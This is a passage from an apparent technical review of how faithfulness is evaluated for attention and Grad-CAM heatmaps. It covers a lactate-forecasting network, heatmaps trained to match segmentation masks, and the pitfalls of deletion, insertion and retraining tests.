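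Some of the increase in error may also come from corrections that the later layers never received in training. Since the network always adds the last value, an experimenter could test this by comparing the masked network with a forecast that repeats that value. If the masked network did worse, masking would have introduced harmful corrections as well as removing useful ones.

The heatmap is also limited in what it can explain because the weights don't depend on the measured values. A learned query represents the variable to predict, and the keys depend only on whether each variable has been measured and how long ago. In the lactate example, the patient's level was dangerously high, and bicarbonate received the largest weight, 0.22. The paper attributes this to the close link between lactate and the body's acid balance. But the weight would have been the same if the patient's bicarbonate and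 lactate had been normal, as long as all the measurements were taken at the same times.

The heatmap also omits the largest part of the prediction, which comes directly from the last lactate value. That value was 16.96, and the network added corrections of 4.13 and 0.24 to predict 21.33. The last value supplied about 80% of the prediction, yet lactate ranked second in the heatmap with a weight of 0.17. Masking that weight leaves the direct contribution intact, whereas changing the lactate value would affect the prediction both directly and through attention. Changing an input therefore tests everything the network does with it, not just the one step that changing a weight tests. Rizzo and colleagues' second test changed neither weights nor inputs within a trained network, because it moved the weights to a different network.

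### Training the heatmap to cover the object

Hundal and colleagues use "attention" for a Grad-CAM heatmap, which they compute from gradients, so the network doesn't multiply anything by it when it predicts. They trained the heatmap to match segmentation masks, which mark the pixels that belong to the object. If $\alpha$ is the average heatmap value inside the mask and $\beta$ the average outside it, they minimised

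$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\,(\beta - \alpha)$$

In six networks tested on breast ultrasound scans and images of pets and flowers, the overlap between heatmap and mask was between 2% and 14% after ordinary training and between 34% and 81% with the added term. The added term makes the maps more plausible by construction, but a network could in principle learn to produce gradients that satisfy the term without changing what the network relies on.

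To test faithfulness, they set pixels to zero in the order of the heatmap and recorded the network's confidence. They also started from an all-zero image and restored the pixels in the same order. Compared with ordinary training, the area under the confidence curve was 13.6% lower for removal and 6.4% higher for insertion, both improvements.

The abstract instead reports a gain of over 35%, measured against networks whose heatmaps had been trained towards regions proposed by CLIP, a general model of images and text. That baseline was easy to beat because its heatmaps overlapped with the masks by only 2% to 13%. The comparison with ordinary training is more informative, and it showed a far smaller gain in faithfulness than in overlap.

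This test could have failed, since Akter and colleagues had also trained Grad-CAM maps with an added term and found better localisation without a consistent gain in faithfulness. But Hundal and colleagues compared different networks, each with its own heatmaps, so the curves depend on the networks as well as the maps. If a network is more sensitive to missing pixels, its confidence falls faster under any ranking. Removing pixels in random order would have measured this sensitivity, and using one network's ranking on the other would have helped to separate the two causes. The insertion result may also partly reflect higher confidence on complete images, since the added term improved accuracy in most comparisons.

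### When removed pixels mislead

Blacking out a cat leaves a picture with a cat-shaped hole, unlike anything in the training data. The network may lose confidence because it has lost evidence, or because it responds unpredictably to such pictures. The hole's outline can also reveal the object's shape.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) demonstrates the problem on artificial data with a deliberately bad ranking that put uninformative features first. Removing features in this order quickly reduced the trained model's performance, as would be expected with a good ranking. When the experimenters retrained the model after each removal, performance stayed the same until they had removed 75% of the features and reached the informative ones.

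However, retraining introduces its own error. According to *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), the new model can learn from information that the original did not use. For example, a heatmap may correctly show that a classifier relied on a cat's ears, but a model retrained on pictures without ears could use the tail and remain accurate. The test would then give the heatmap too low a score.

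Replacing pixels with something other than black doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared fill values and found a trade-off between removing information and keeping the images similar to those the network was trained on. Insertion tests start from an image unlike the training images, so they favour heatmaps that restore a familiar one in few steps. The maps of Hundal and colleagues may have had this advantage because they cover most of the object, which the test therefore restores first.

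Some tasks allow a more natural replacement. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) examines detectors of edited photographs, where restoring the original pixels removes the edit without leaving a hole. A similar test might work for replayed speech, because every replay has an original recording. An experimenter could replace one frequency band of the replay with the same band from the original and measure how the detector's score changes. This would test the handcrafted cues by altering the sound itself, which the July study did not do.
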